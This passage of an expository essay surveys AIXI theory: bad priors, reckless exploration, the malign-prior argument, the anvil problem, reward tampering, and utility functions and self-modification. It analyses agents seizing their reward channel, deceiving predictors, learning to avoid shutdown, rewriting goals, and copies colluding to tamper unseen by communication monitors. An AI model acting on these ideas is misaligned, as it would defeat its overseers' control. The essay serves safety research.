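To prove this, suppose policy B seems to beat policy A, and consider a history after which the two first choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 for ever if the agent takes A's action and 0 for ever if it takes any other. A does better than B there, so B does not beat A. The environment is easy to compute even if A is not, because its program only has to store one finite history and one action. Even a robot that drives into the wall all day is Pareto optimal, since some environment rewards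 it for doing exactly that.

The other standards that theorists have proposed don't rescue AIXI either.

| Standard | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Best policy for the true environment | The agent would have to know the environment in advance |
| Pareto optimality | Every policy meets it |
| Maximum score on the intelligence scale | Depends on the choice of machine |
| Approaching the informed agent's average reward in every environment | No policy can do this over all computable environments |
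| Eventually acting optimally, on average over time | Some agents achieve it, but AIXI does not |

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. The agent is perfectly rational in that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and takes the best action given those beliefs. This rationality puts almost no limit on what the agent does, because a suitable prior can make nearly any behaviour the best one.

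A natural programming language may avoid this trouble, and people might never build AIXI on a dogmatic machine, but nobody has managed to define what makes a machine natural. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Requiring short translators to and from a reference machine would still leave somebody to choose that machine.

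These results show that bad priors exist, but not that they are common. They don't refute the argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward, but they limit it to AIXI with a reasonable prior, and "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

### Exploration and traps

More exploration might correct for a bad prior. A robot that tried every office now and then would soon discover that nothing terrible happens. Some agents, such as BayesExp, are designed to explore this much. BayesExp adds bursts of exploration to an agent like AIXI whenever it expects to learn enough from them, and it is eventually optimal on average whichever machine it uses.

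AIXI may stop exploring even with a sensible prior. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) gives an example with two actions. The first always gives a reward of 0.5, while the second gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent assigns probability 1/2 to that step never coming and 1/4 to the second action giving 1 from the start. It discounts future rewards at $\gamma = 0.9$.

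At the first step, a policy of trying the uncertain action once is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, compared with 0.5 for always taking the safe action, so the agent explores. If it tries the uncertain action at step 100 and gets a reward of 0, its belief that the action will never give reward rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent never tries again. If the action starts to give reward at step 150, the agent will miss half the available reward for the rest of its life.

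The stronger standard that Cohen and colleagues examine rules this out. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every computable environment $\nu$,

$$V^{*}_{\nu}(h_{<t})-V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t})\to 0$$

with probability 1 as $t$ grows. Here $h_{<t}$ is the history before step $t$, $V^{\pi}_{\nu}$ is the value of the agent's policy from that point, and $V^{*}_{\nu}$ is the value of the best policy from the same point. Leike and Hutter listed this standard as impossible to meet, but a later agent called Inq meets it if it discounts geometrically.

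The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal, because even the best policy could do no better from there. This is a weak requirement, but Cohen and colleagues prove that meeting it is ruinous in a dangerous world.

The proof shows that the agent must keep trying every computable sequence of actions, of any length, that it has unlimited opportunities to try. Suppose it has tried one such sequence 50 times, always with bad results, and never tries it again. Another computable environment matches everything the agent has seen so far, but gives the maximum reward for ever after the 51st attempt. The agent would never get that reward, so it would not be asymptotically optimal in that environment. The same reasoning applies after any number of attempts.

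Some of those sequences may destroy the agent. If each attempt has a probability of at least $\delta$ of destroying it, the probability that it survives $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\delta)^n$. At $\delta = 0.001$, this bound is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 0.005 per cent after 10,000. Over an unlimited life, the agent is certain either to be destroyed or to have no recognisable opportunity left to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call this second outcome incapacitation, because they argue that any capable agent in the real world could find some way to destroy itself.

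The theorem assumes that the true environment doesn't offer near-maximum reward forever, because an agent that found such a reward could stop exploring. Even without this assumption, all the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues know of explore this recklessly. The theorem also covers any event that shows up in the agent's history, including harm to people. For example, an agent that repeatedly has the chance to start a fire in the office will eventually start one to find out what happens.

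However, the theorem does not specify when disaster would occur. An agent could explore so rarely that disaster was unlikely for a very long time, and its working life, if finite, might end before then. "Incapacitation" also seems too negative a word for some cases, because an agent that had made itself truly indestructible would fit the definition too.

Most research on reinforcement learning avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can always get back to any state it has left, so that no mistake is permanent. Under that assumption, and with a horizon that keeps growing, an agent like AIXI eventually acts optimally. But the real world has traps, from which an agent can't recover. Cohen and colleagues describe how one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely, but it bothered him that he could never settle the question. AIXI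 may also leave such questions unsettled, and Cohen and colleagues think this is reasonable. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor.

### The argument that the universal prior is malign

Leike and Hutter had to choose a strange machine to make AIXI misbehave, but Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2016 that the universal prior might be dangerous even on an ordinary one. Some short programs simulate entire universes, and intelligent beings might evolve in some of these. The beings might work out that predictors in other worlds give weight to the program that contains them, and that they could influence those predictors by controlling the part of their universe that the program prints. They would print accurate forecasts until an important decision came up, and then print a false one that served their goals.

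The argument starts from the claim that a universe with intelligent beings can have a short program. In *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Mark Xu makes a rough estimate using Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. The rule takes as little as 6 bytes in a suitable language. Xu allows 8 bytes for a starting pattern that leads to intelligent life and 2 for a rule that picks which cell to print, for a total of 16. The 8 bytes are a guess, based on patterns of 10 or 12 cells that can grow without limit or copy themselves, which is far simpler than intelligence. He gives a range of 10 to 1,000 bytes. The prior ignores how long a program has to run.

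The next claim is that any program that models the data's actual source is long. To predict what a person will type, it must simulate physics and then pick out one keyboard on one planet. Xu thinks that anyone using the prior for an important decision would have at least a megabyte of information for a program to account for. A program for a universe with beings in it would be small by comparison, even at 1,000 bytes. But this comparison unfairly favours the beings' program, which must also reproduce the megabyte.

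The beings would also need a motive to spend resources on simulating other worlds, since they would never learn whether the plan had worked. Xu replies that the resources required are roughly fixed, while the number of worlds the beings could influence is vast. Xu also thinks that if many civilisations tried this with different aims, their efforts might not cancel out, because a program's weight in the prior falls exponentially with its length and the simplest civilisation could dominate.

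They would also need access to whatever their program prints. The simplest rule might be to print one cell from the first moment of the universe, long before anybody exists to control it. A rule that starts later need not be much longer, because a large number can have a short description, and an honest program must also start printing at some late moment.

A program whose forecasts are honest at first and deceptive later need not be longer than one whose forecasts are always honest. It needs no instruction to lie, because it contains only the laws of a universe, and the lie follows from the plans of beings who live there.

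The guarantee on prediction errors does not prevent such a lie either. The bound still holds, and a program that makes a confident false forecast loses its weight as soon as observations contradict it. But the bound counts all errors equally, and a single error at the wrong moment could be enough for the lie to succeed. An agent is more vulnerable than a predictor, because if the false forecast is that some action will end all reward, the agent avoids the action and never finds out that the forecast was wrong.

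### Cohen's rebuttal

The beings' influence then depends on whether their program has more weight than competing programs that don't manipulate predictions. Xu thinks the beings can gain an advantage by being selective. They can ignore worlds where nobody uses the prior for anything important, or where the local machine gives their universe little weight. He guesses that only one world in a million to one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By concentrating on these cases, the beings would gain an advantage of 30 to 40 bits.

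In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter reply that an honest program can also be selective, because it can draw its forecasts directly from the set of important worlds without any beings making the selection. They compare three explanations of the same data.

| Explanation | What its program has to specify |
|---|---|
| Plain physics | The laws of our world, and where in it the data comes from |
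| Direct sampling | What makes a world important, which important world is ours, and where in it the data comes from |
| Intelligent beings | A universe that produces them, their decision to broadcast such data, which important world they pick, and where in it the data comes from |

The beings don't know which world's predictor they are addressing, so they have to pick at random. Christiano had suggested that a cleverer explanation could be more probable than direct sampling, because direct sampling is so unlikely to locate the data. Cohen and Hutter call this a mistake, because the beings are just as unlikely to pick our world and the right place within it.

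That point seems right. Once the shared bits are subtracted, the dispute is about whether a definition of "important world" takes more bits to specify than a universe whose inhabitants work out the definition for themselves and then act on it. Cohen and Hutter think the definition is much shorter, because intelligence alone doesn't make anyone adopt such an impractical scheme. But they don't calculate its length, and writing "important" as a computer program might well take more than the 16 bytes Xu allows for a small universe. Neither side has figures that could settle the question.

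Cohen and Hutter add that if the beings really were the simplest explanation of our data, we should also believe that something like Descartes's demon, a powerful deceiver, controls everything we perceive. Most people will find this absurd, but not everyone in the debate does. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument* (2024) maintains that Christiano's reasoning depends little on the universal prior and can be replaced by a more general argument.

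### Whether the beings could know what to influence

The online post *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (2024) disputes a different step. The universal prior is incomputable, so beings inside a program cannot run it or simulate anyone who does. At best, they can simulate people who use a computable approximation.

This causes trouble in two ways. First, if the approximation runs the beings' own universe, the beings are simulating a world that is simulating them. The inner copy always runs slower than the original, so they have already acted by the time they see which of their actions the predictor reads. Second, anyone who wants forecasts in a reasonable time will prefer fast programs, and a program that simulates a whole universe before it prints anything is extremely slow. The beings would therefore have almost no weight in a practical approximation they could understand,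 and could not work out how to use their influence over the true universal prior.

One reply in the discussion compares the beings to one of ten experts who advise a government. The expert can guess whom the government will trust, and exploit that, without building a copy of the government, so the beings might also manage with rough reasoning. The post's author responded that rough reasoning may not be good enough in a problem that refers to itself, where a small error can change the answer completely.

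Cole Wyeth was also sceptical at first, but came to take the argument more seriously. In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, he imagines Adversaria, a simple universe whose inhabitants run a huge number of simulations of worlds like ours. They can pause a simulation at a pivotal moment and change what happens next. The universal prior gives Adversaria substantial weight because it is simple, so an observer who trusts that prior might have to expect to be inside one of its simulations. A commenter on the post doubted that the example would hold up if stated precisely, and pointed out that any real machine would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.

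Nobody has proved either position. Each step of the malign-prior argument is possible, but its conclusion depends on comparing the lengths of programs that nobody has written. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano considers the argument only possibly correct for the advanced AI systems people will end up building. We don't know what a typical universal prior would lead AIXI to believe when it matters most.

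### A false belief that looks like a wrong goal

Researchers worry that a trained system may learn a goal that fits its training but differs from the intended one in new situations, a problem called goal misgeneralisation. AIXI seems to avoid this because its definition fixes its goal. A commenter on Wyeth's *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* (2026) gave this as a reason to doubt that AIXI is much use for studying alignment.

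Wyeth replied that AIXI still has to learn what produces its rewards. If a malign hypothesis has too much weight in its prior, the agent might keep believing in what he calls a "deranged reward-generating mechanism". It would still be maximising expected reward as defined, but an observer would think it had the wrong goal.

Suppose the cleaning robot believes that from next January its reward will depend on how many chairs it has stacked against the fire exit. When January comes, it will stack chairs for the reward, caring about neither chairs nor cleaning. Its overseers might still conclude that it had wanted to stack chairs all along and had only pretended to care about cleaning. But it will stop within a few steps if stacking earns nothing, whereas a robot whose goal was to stack chairs would carry on whatever its reward.

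The dogmatic robot is harder to diagnose. It never enters an office, so it appears to dislike them, and it never gets the evidence that would change its mind. Its overseers could carry it into an office and let it receive an ordinary reward there, but this would not change its belief. Under $\nu$, the robot is punished only if it chooses to depart from $\pi$, and being carried is not its choice.

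Wyeth is unsure how far the comparison goes. It relies on separating an agent's goals from its beliefs, which he thinks may not always be possible. The failure also differs from the one people fear in trained systems, which may not be trying to maximise reward. Cohen commented that researchers first described this kind of failure in AIXI, although he doubts it is a likely problem for highly advanced agents.

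## An agent that does not model itself as part of the world

No prior can make AIXI consider that a machine in the world produces its decisions, even though the choice of prior can make it believe almost anything about the world outside it. Every candidate program in the AIXI equation takes the agent's actions as input and outputs percepts, so it can react to actions but never generates them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, by Wyeth and Hutter, therefore calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's view that mind and matter are separate. They compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't think the game is simulating him.

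AIXI is also outside its own hypotheses because it is incomputable. Its mixture contains only worlds that a program can generate, and no program can run AIXI, so none of these worlds contains an exact copy of it. The computable version, AIXI*tl*, is likewise missing from its own hypotheses, because it takes far longer to run than any program it considers. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant describe AIXI as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than its environment. An embedded agent is made of the same stuff as its environment, which can change or destroy it.

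Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI predicts well even in a world that no program generates. Over its whole life, its predictions are never much worse than those of any computable predictor. But the known guarantees about its actions assume that the mixture includes the true world. A world containing AIXI is not in the mixture, so those guarantees do not apply, and nobody knows whether AIXI would act well there.

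### The anvil problem

Suppose the cleaning robot runs a close approximation of AIXI on a computer in a cupboard, with a heavy toolbox on the shelf above. Critics doubt that the robot would avoid dropping the toolbox on the computer. They call this the anvil problem, because such an agent might drop an anvil on its head to see what happens.

*The Problem with AIXI* (Bensinger, 2014) makes the critics' case in a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI called Xia. Bensinger grants that the agent could learn to predict everything its sensors report about its computer, even if engineers added a scanner that read every transistor. But he argues that it would still plan as if all its later actions will come from correct reasoning about an intact memory, because the equation makes every future action a perfect choice. Its plans therefore cannot account for a blow that scrambles its memory.

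The agent would use its past experience to predict what it will see after the blow. If it has always been in a laboratory, it would probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has learned that its lens gets dirty, it might expect a smashed camera to give a clearer view.

AIXI gives some weight to a future without percepts, which Martin and colleagues interpret as death. Bensinger thinks this weight is too small to help. He argues that for every program that reproduces a long, complicated history and then stops producing output, a simpler one reproduces the same history and continues. Someone repeatedly burned by a toaster, for example, doesn't conclude that making toast will end the universe. Wyeth disagrees in a comment on *The Problem with AIXI*. Some programs loop for ever without printing anything more, and he sees no reason one of these could not sometimes be the most plausible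 explanation.

Even if Bensinger is right, an agent that fails to foresee its destruction need not seek it. Let $p$ be the agent's credence that crushing the computer ends all reward, $g$ its credence that doing so raises the reward to 1 for good, and $r$ its present reward per step. If it expects no change otherwise, it crushes the computer only when

$$g\,(1-r) > p\,r$$

At a reward of 0.8, the agent would have to think the improvement more than four times as likely as the disaster, and at 0.95, more than 19 times as likely. These thresholds don't depend on the number of steps left. Without evidence about its computer, the agent may assign both outcomes tiny probabilities, and their ratio then depends on the prior.

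Neglect seems the more likely failure. Suppose the toolbox has a 10 per cent chance of falling, the robot has 1,000 steps left with a reward of 0.8 each, and it forgoes one step's reward if it moves the toolbox. Moving it preserves an expected reward of $0.1 \times p \times 800$, or $80p$, so the robot moves it only if $p$ is above 1 per cent. Whether the robot protects itself therefore depends on whether evidence can raise $p$ that far.

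### Learning about the machine from evidence

Xia proposes training the agent for a long time in a controlled laboratory, where engineers make small, barely safe changes to its hardware. For example, they might stick a magnet to a fuse and let the agent see its right arm slow down. According to Wyeth, Hutter also expects the anvil problem not to matter in practice. An agent with a camera can watch its own hand write and read what it has written, so it will form a model of its body. That model might lack only the part that produces and stores its actions.

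The mathematics partly supports this. A world in which every command stops working once the toolbox has landed is an ordinary computable environment, in which the agent's later actions don't affect the program's output. AIXI would then falsely believe that it will go on choosing actions without effect, but it would avoid the accident for much the same reason as an agent with the true belief.

AIXI still needs evidence for that hypothesis, and watching another robot break may not provide it. Bensinger observes that people have never experienced their own deaths either, but they see others die and think of themselves as similar. AIXI can predict what happens to another robot's body, but it has no hypothesis in which its own decisions come from a machine of the same kind.

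One commenter on the dialogue suggested a case that needs no such comparison. The agent runs on several linked computers in different cities, and each time one breaks, the agent can no longer see or act in that city. After a few losses, it could predict what losing all the computers would do.

Damage that changes the agent's decisions is harder for it to learn about. Suppose engineers briefly interfere with the computer, so that it sends the command "right" when the AIXI equation would have chosen "left", and the arm moves right. The original definition doesn't specify how AIXI should treat a past action that it would not have chosen. In the obvious extension, AIXI accepts the recorded action as its own. Some AIXI researchers prefer a variant in which the agent works out what it would have chosen and compares this with the recorded action.

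| Version | Action it attributes to itself | Movement it sees | What it can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious extension | Right | Right | Commands work normally |
| Variant that recomputes its choices | Left | Right | Something in the world can alter its commands |

The variant could learn from harmless interference that events inside the computer affect what its commands do. It would then have good reason to think that crushing the computer would permanently stop its commands from working, though it would still treat its decisions as coming from outside the world.

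This is a promising repair for an exact AIXI, but any real machine would only approximate AIXI, so its choices would sometimes be wrong even without interference. As it improved, it might mistake its own earlier errors for tampering and seek more computing power to prevent them. Nobody has proved whether this would happen.

### Pain and supervision

Engineers could also lower the reward whenever the agent approaches something dangerous, much as pain protects children before they understand injury. *The Problem with AIXI* objects that the agent would learn what its supervisors think is dangerous, and they may overlook unusual hazards. It adds that, as with punishments for tampering, the agent might learn that the penalties stop when nobody is watching.

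The remaining objection is that the penalty may be too small. Suppose an agent earns 0.5 per step, has 1,000 steps left, and sees a 1 per cent chance of finding a reward of 1 per step at the bottom of a cliff. If it thinks the fall is otherwise harmless, it expects to gain 5 by jumping, so a penalty of 0.5 at the cliff edge will not stop it. Bensinger concludes that the agent would have to expect a penalty about as large as all the reward it could still earn.

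A pain sensor built into the robot's body would work without a supervisor. But it would be part of the reward channel, so the agent would have the same reason to disconnect it as to cover its camera.

Several commenters replied that people are no better designed. One said that his children would have been maimed or killed long ago without constant supervision. Bensinger answered that a realistic self-model may be necessary but not sufficient for avoiding such accidents. He also conceded that his criticism would be very wrong if AIXI began with no conception of death and eventually acquired one. Whether AIXI can acquire one is the right test, and the recomputing variant may pass it for practical purposes. The ordinary version probably passes only if its early experience includes enough damage to learn from and none that destroys it.

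### When the agent predicts its own actions

A more direct remedy is to treat actions like percepts, as events that the agent's hypotheses have to explain. Wyeth and Hutter study an agent they call joint AIXI, which applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence of actions and percepts and predicts the next percept from the history and its latest action. Critics had generally assumed that this approach would fail, but Wyeth and Hutter found no earlier detailed analysis of it.

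With this change, an action becomes evidence about the world. In the following example, the agent gives each hypothesis a credence of one half and can choose L or R.

| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent chooses L | L pays | R pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

AIXI's hypotheses don't predict its own choices, so it values L at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 and takes R. Joint AIXI treats choosing L as evidence for the first hypothesis. Its credence in that hypothesis, given L, is 0.9, so it values L at 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 and takes L. This is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news. AIXI follows causal decision theory, which counts only what an action causes.

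Evidential reasoning can go wrong when an agent knows itself well. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly, because a damaged agent would do many other things badly. If that is its only reason for going left, the path on the right may be a good one that it is avoiding by mistake.

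Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's mixture can fail to predict a very simple environment, in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and receives that number as its reward. For some sequence of choices, the probability that the mixture gives to the rewards so far shrinks towards zero. With the usual AIXI mixture, this probability is guaranteed never to fall below a fixed positive value, because that mixture always gives this environment some weight.

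The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and no program could produce the harmful sequence. Wyeth and Hutter consider this worst case because joint AIXI is incomputable, so its actions also come from outside its hypotheses. They don't show that the agent would choose such a sequence.

If the agent rescales its probabilities at every step so that they sum to one, it learns to predict any deterministic computable environment, as long as it keeps receiving percepts. Its probability for the correct next percept approaches 1 even if an adversary picks the actions.

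Together, the two results imply that the original mixture loses probability to hypotheses in which no percept arrives at all, because the wrong percept's share of the probability falls to zero after rescaling. If a missing percept means death, then for some sequences of actions joint AIXI will keep expecting a real chance of dying, even in a perfectly safe world. By contrast, AIXI's estimate of that chance falls to zero as it survives.

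The positive result concerns only prediction, and it doesn't cover environments with an element of chance. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to those environments but leave the question open. They also don't know whether joint AIXI would act well in ordinary environments when it chooses its own actions. So no one has proved either that joint AIXI has the anvil problem or that it avoids it.

### Agents inside their own hypotheses

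Joint AIXI still can't contain an exact model of itself. If two agents playing rock-paper-scissors each try to simulate the other, neither simulation ever finishes. A reflective oracle avoids this loop. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. If a program uses the oracle to predict its own output and then outputs the opposite, no definite answer can be right, so the oracle answers at random.

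In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used a reflective oracle to define a reflective AIXI that belongs to the same class as its environments. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it, partly because at least one reflective oracle is limit computable, which means a randomised program could keep improving its approximation of the agent. But reflective AIXI itself needs unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would regard an upgrade to its own hardware. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Jessica Taylor, uses the same kind of oracle to find suitable beliefs for Self-AIXI, an agent that is uncertain about its own policy and plans one step ahead.

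*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* replaces environments with universes. A universe generates the agent's actions as well as its percepts, and may include other agents that are learning at the same time. The framework's predictor, a reflective universal inductor, can include among its hypotheses, without contradiction, universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Meulemans, Nasser and their colleagues prove that such a predictor exists. Because the hypotheses include the agent's true universe, the agent's predictions, including those about itself, converge on the truth.

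Such an agent also behaves differently towards agents like itself. A universe in which two agents share most of their code has a shorter description than one in which they share none, so the prior gives it a higher probability. The agent therefore treats its own choice as evidence of what a similar agent will do.

Suppose two copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. An agent that considers the other's choice independent of its own always expects to do better by defecting. An embedded agent that is certain its copy will match it compares 0.6 with 0.3 and cooperates. A less certain embedded agent still cooperates if it thinks a match is more than about 77 per cent likely.

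The same reasoning can make a bad prior worse. The dogmatic robot described earlier stayed in the corridor because it believed the world would punish it for leaving. An embedded robot may also take its own departure as evidence that it lives in a universe with low rewards. Embeddedness corrects one of the agent's false assumptions but does not make its other beliefs reasonable. Meulemans and colleagues prove that, for any deterministic policy and environment, some beliefs make that policy the agent's best response.

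Other frameworks change more. In Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence, the agent is a set of bits that the environment computes. Wyeth and Hutter think this captures every problem of embeddedness but assumes too little to be a useful theory of intelligence. Demski and Garrabrant object that it measures an agent from the viewpoint of a designer outside the universe, which no embedded agent can occupy. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) also has the environment compute the agent, and uses that environment as the reference machine for measuring complexity. This is a natural choice of machine, but the agent can't use it without already knowing what world it is in.

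### What the boundary means for tampering

The argument that AIXI would seize control of its reward depends on AIXI learning how the reward reaches it. The part of the robot that AIXI fails to model is not the part that delivers the reward.

| Part of the robot | What AIXI can learn about it | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and cable | How changing them alters the reward | Tampers if that pays |
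| Memory cell that stores the reward | How changing it alters the reward | Overwrites it if that pays |
| Motors and battery | Commands fail without them | Protects them once it has evidence |
| Processor and memory that produce its actions | At best, that damage makes its commands fail | May neglect them |

The tampering argument depends only on the first two rows, so dualism does little to weaken it. Bensinger also expects AIXI to seize control of its reward. The last row affects what happens afterwards. An agent that opens its own computer to reach the reward cell might wreck the processor next to it. With a 1 in 1,000 chance of such an accident each day, it would have only about a one in three chance of still running after three years.

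Bensinger infers that dualistic agents are not plausible candidates for a dangerous superintelligence, because they would not understand how to improve themselves. This seems too reassuring, because other AI systems are ordinary parts of the environment and AIXI can predict what they would do. Bensinger also says that an AIXI building computable AIs to work in the world would soon learn not to build dualists. A dualistic agent could therefore guard its reward by building AIs that do model themselves as part of the world.

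Designers also can't keep the carelessness for long if they want a useful robot, because they would have to teach it that its commands stop working when its computer breaks. Being switched off has the same effect, so the robot would learn to avoid that too. Ring and Orseau examined agents whose code is part of the environment, so the environment can read and rewrite it. A reward-seeking agent of this kind with a delusion box behaves like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code, because the box supplies the reward and only the code still needs protection.

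An embedded agent's tendency to cooperate with its copies could create a further risk. If people used one copy to guard another, the guard might reason that helping the other copy to tamper is good evidence that the other copy would do the same for it. They could cooperate without exchanging messages, so monitoring their communications would not reveal it. The agent would have less reason to expect such help from guards with a different design and different goals.

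## Replacing the reward with a utility function or a goal to be learned

AIXI has a motive to tamper with its camera because it maximises a sum of rewards and the camera affects those rewards. A designer could keep AIXI's prior and its search for the best action, and replace only the sum of rewards with another objective. If the new agent behaved well, the problem would be the reward, but if it still did harm, maximisation would be at least part of the problem.

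The usual replacement is a utility function, a rule that scores whole histories or states of the world. In *Universal agents and utility functions*, Heinisch imagines an AIXI that receives reward whenever a man called Bob pushes a button. It could earn reward by furthering Bob's goals, but also by threatening him, deceiving him or getting someone else to push the button. A utility function could instead score the things in the world that Bob cares about. Heinisch calls using a utility function strictly harder than using rewards. The designer has to write the whole function in advance, and any reward scheme is itself a utility function, one that scores a history by its rewards.

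Heinisch also calls the approach strictly safer, which seems too strong. Bob can change what he rewards from day to day, but a mistaken utility function stays mistaken unless the agent lets someone change it.

### Scoring whole histories

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* gives AIXI a utility function in its most general form. The environment no longer has to return rewards, only observations. The designer supplies a function $u$ that gives a number to every complete history, and the agent follows the policy with the highest expected utility:

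$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\int u\;dP_{\xi^{\pi}}$$

Here $P_{\xi^{\pi}}$ is the distribution over histories that results when policy $\pi$ interacts with the universal mixture $\xi$. In ordinary AIXI, $u$ is the sum of discounted rewards. If missing probability is interpreted as death, $u$ must also assign a value to histories that end.

Wyeth and Hutter require $u$ to be continuous, which means that as a history gets longer, the gap between the best and worst scores it could still end with must shrink to zero. Discounted reward meets this condition. With rewards between 0 and 1 and $\gamma = 0.95$, the total can reach 20, but everything after the first 100 steps can add only about 0.12.

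Continuity guarantees that a best policy exists. If only the first $n$ steps counted, the agent would have finitely many policies to compare, because it has finitely many actions and percepts, so there would be a best one. Continuity makes the effect of later steps on utility arbitrarily small once $n$ is large enough, so a best policy also exists for the whole history. The earlier example of an agent that could always earn more by waiting one more step violates this condition, because however long the agent has waited, it could still score almost 1 by acting soon or 0 by never acting.

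Some discontinuous goals have a best policy anyway. For example, a robot that scores 1 if it ever cleans the floor, and 0 otherwise, can clean the floor now. But a best policy is not guaranteed in general for goals of this kind, or for goals that depend only on the infinitely distant future, such as having a clean floor infinitely often.

A continuous utility function can still reward the wrong behaviour. Histories contain only actions and percepts, and a robot that earns discounted points for images of a clean floor will tape a photograph of one over its lens. The function could also take the robot's actions into account. Everitt and colleagues point out that if some fixed policy reliably does the job, there is a function that gives reward only while the agent follows that policy. In one of their small grids, such a function would reward the agent for stepping up, stepping right and then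 stopping. This prevents tampering, but, as with the dogmatic prior, a designer who could write the function could just run the policy. Utility functions over histories can therefore express safe goals, but it is hard to find one without first solving the whole task.

### Scoring a learned model of the world

People often judge how things are going without observing them. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, gives the example of his dogs, which are out of sight while he writes. He believes they are resting in the kitchen and is content with that, because his motives depend on his model of the world and not directly on what he sees. He proposes the same arrangement for an artificial agent, which would first learn a model $q$ from its history $h$ and then score the states of that model:

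$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q)\;u_q(h,z)$$

In this formula, $z$ is a possible history of the model's hidden states. If a clean floor scores 1 and a dirty one 0, and the robot is 90 per cent sure that the floor is clean, the result is 0.9. Putting a photograph over the lens doesn't raise the result, because the robot's model includes the photograph, so the image is no longer evidence about the floor.

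Hibbard tests the idea on two small environments with a delusion box. In one, the agent can directly observe a true-or-false value, which the environment redraws at random every four steps. The agent scores 1 each time it correctly predicts the next value. It can be certain three times out of four and has to guess the fourth, so it averages (3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875. If it kept the box on, it couldn't see the value and would average 0.5, so it leaves the box off.

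This agent protects its view of the world because it needs accurate beliefs to score well. Hibbard notes that the agent loses this motive in a deterministic world it has fully learned, since further observation would tell it nothing. He also says he has two examples and no general proof. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* develops a related formal setting in which the agent never perceives its reward but can estimate it by running an experiment, which may involve a loss. The paper derives a bound on the agent's regret.

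The agent has no model when its designers switch it on, so they can't refer to a variable in it. They have to describe what they value and hope that the description will match something the agent learns later. Hibbard's example is a utility of 1 when "John Smith" is healthy, where the description of Smith might include his name, his address and some photographs. The description could match nothing, in which case the agent fails or keeps looking, or it could match several things. Designers can avoid the problem in chess by writing the model themselves, but Hibbard thinks that a model-based utility function is impossible for a world about which they know nothing. He places the physical world between these cases and assumes that a suitable matching algorithm exists without describing one, which leaves much of the original difficulty unsolved.

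Scoring the state of the world doesn't by itself rule out tampering, because the agent's sensors are part of that state. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a utility function that scores a state by the reward sensor's reading in that state. An agent with this function would tamper as readily as AIXI. To avoid this, the function has to depend only on the floor.

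### Whether the agent would rewrite its goal

An agent that can edit its own code might replace its utility function with one that is easier to satisfy. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical chess program that works through a text interface. The program discovers that a certain command makes its utility function return 1 whatever happens on the board. Whether it sends the command depends on how it evaluates plans.

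Suppose the cleaning robot can keep the floor clean 80 per cent of the time, which is worth 0.8 per step under its present goal. If it installs a goal that always returns 1, it will have no reason to clean, and the floor will be clean only 30 per cent of the time.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Keep the goal | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goal it will have then | Its present policy | 0.8 | 1 | Rewrites |
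| Ignorant | Its present goal | Its present policy | 0.8 | 0.8 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | Its present goal | The policy it will have then | 0.8 | 0.3 | Keeps the goal |

In symbols, the three agents maximise

$$Q^{\text{he}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{k+1}\Bigr]\qquad Q^{\text{ig}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Bigr]\qquad Q^{\text{re}}=\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}\Bigl[\sum_{k\ge t}\gamma^{k-t}u_{t}\Bigr]$$

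where $u_t$ is the agent's utility function at the present step $t$ and $u_{k+1}$ is the one that its action at step $k$ installs. The expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ig}}$ assumes that the present policy will choose every later action, while $\mathbb{E}_{\text{re}}$ allows for the effect of rewriting on later choices.

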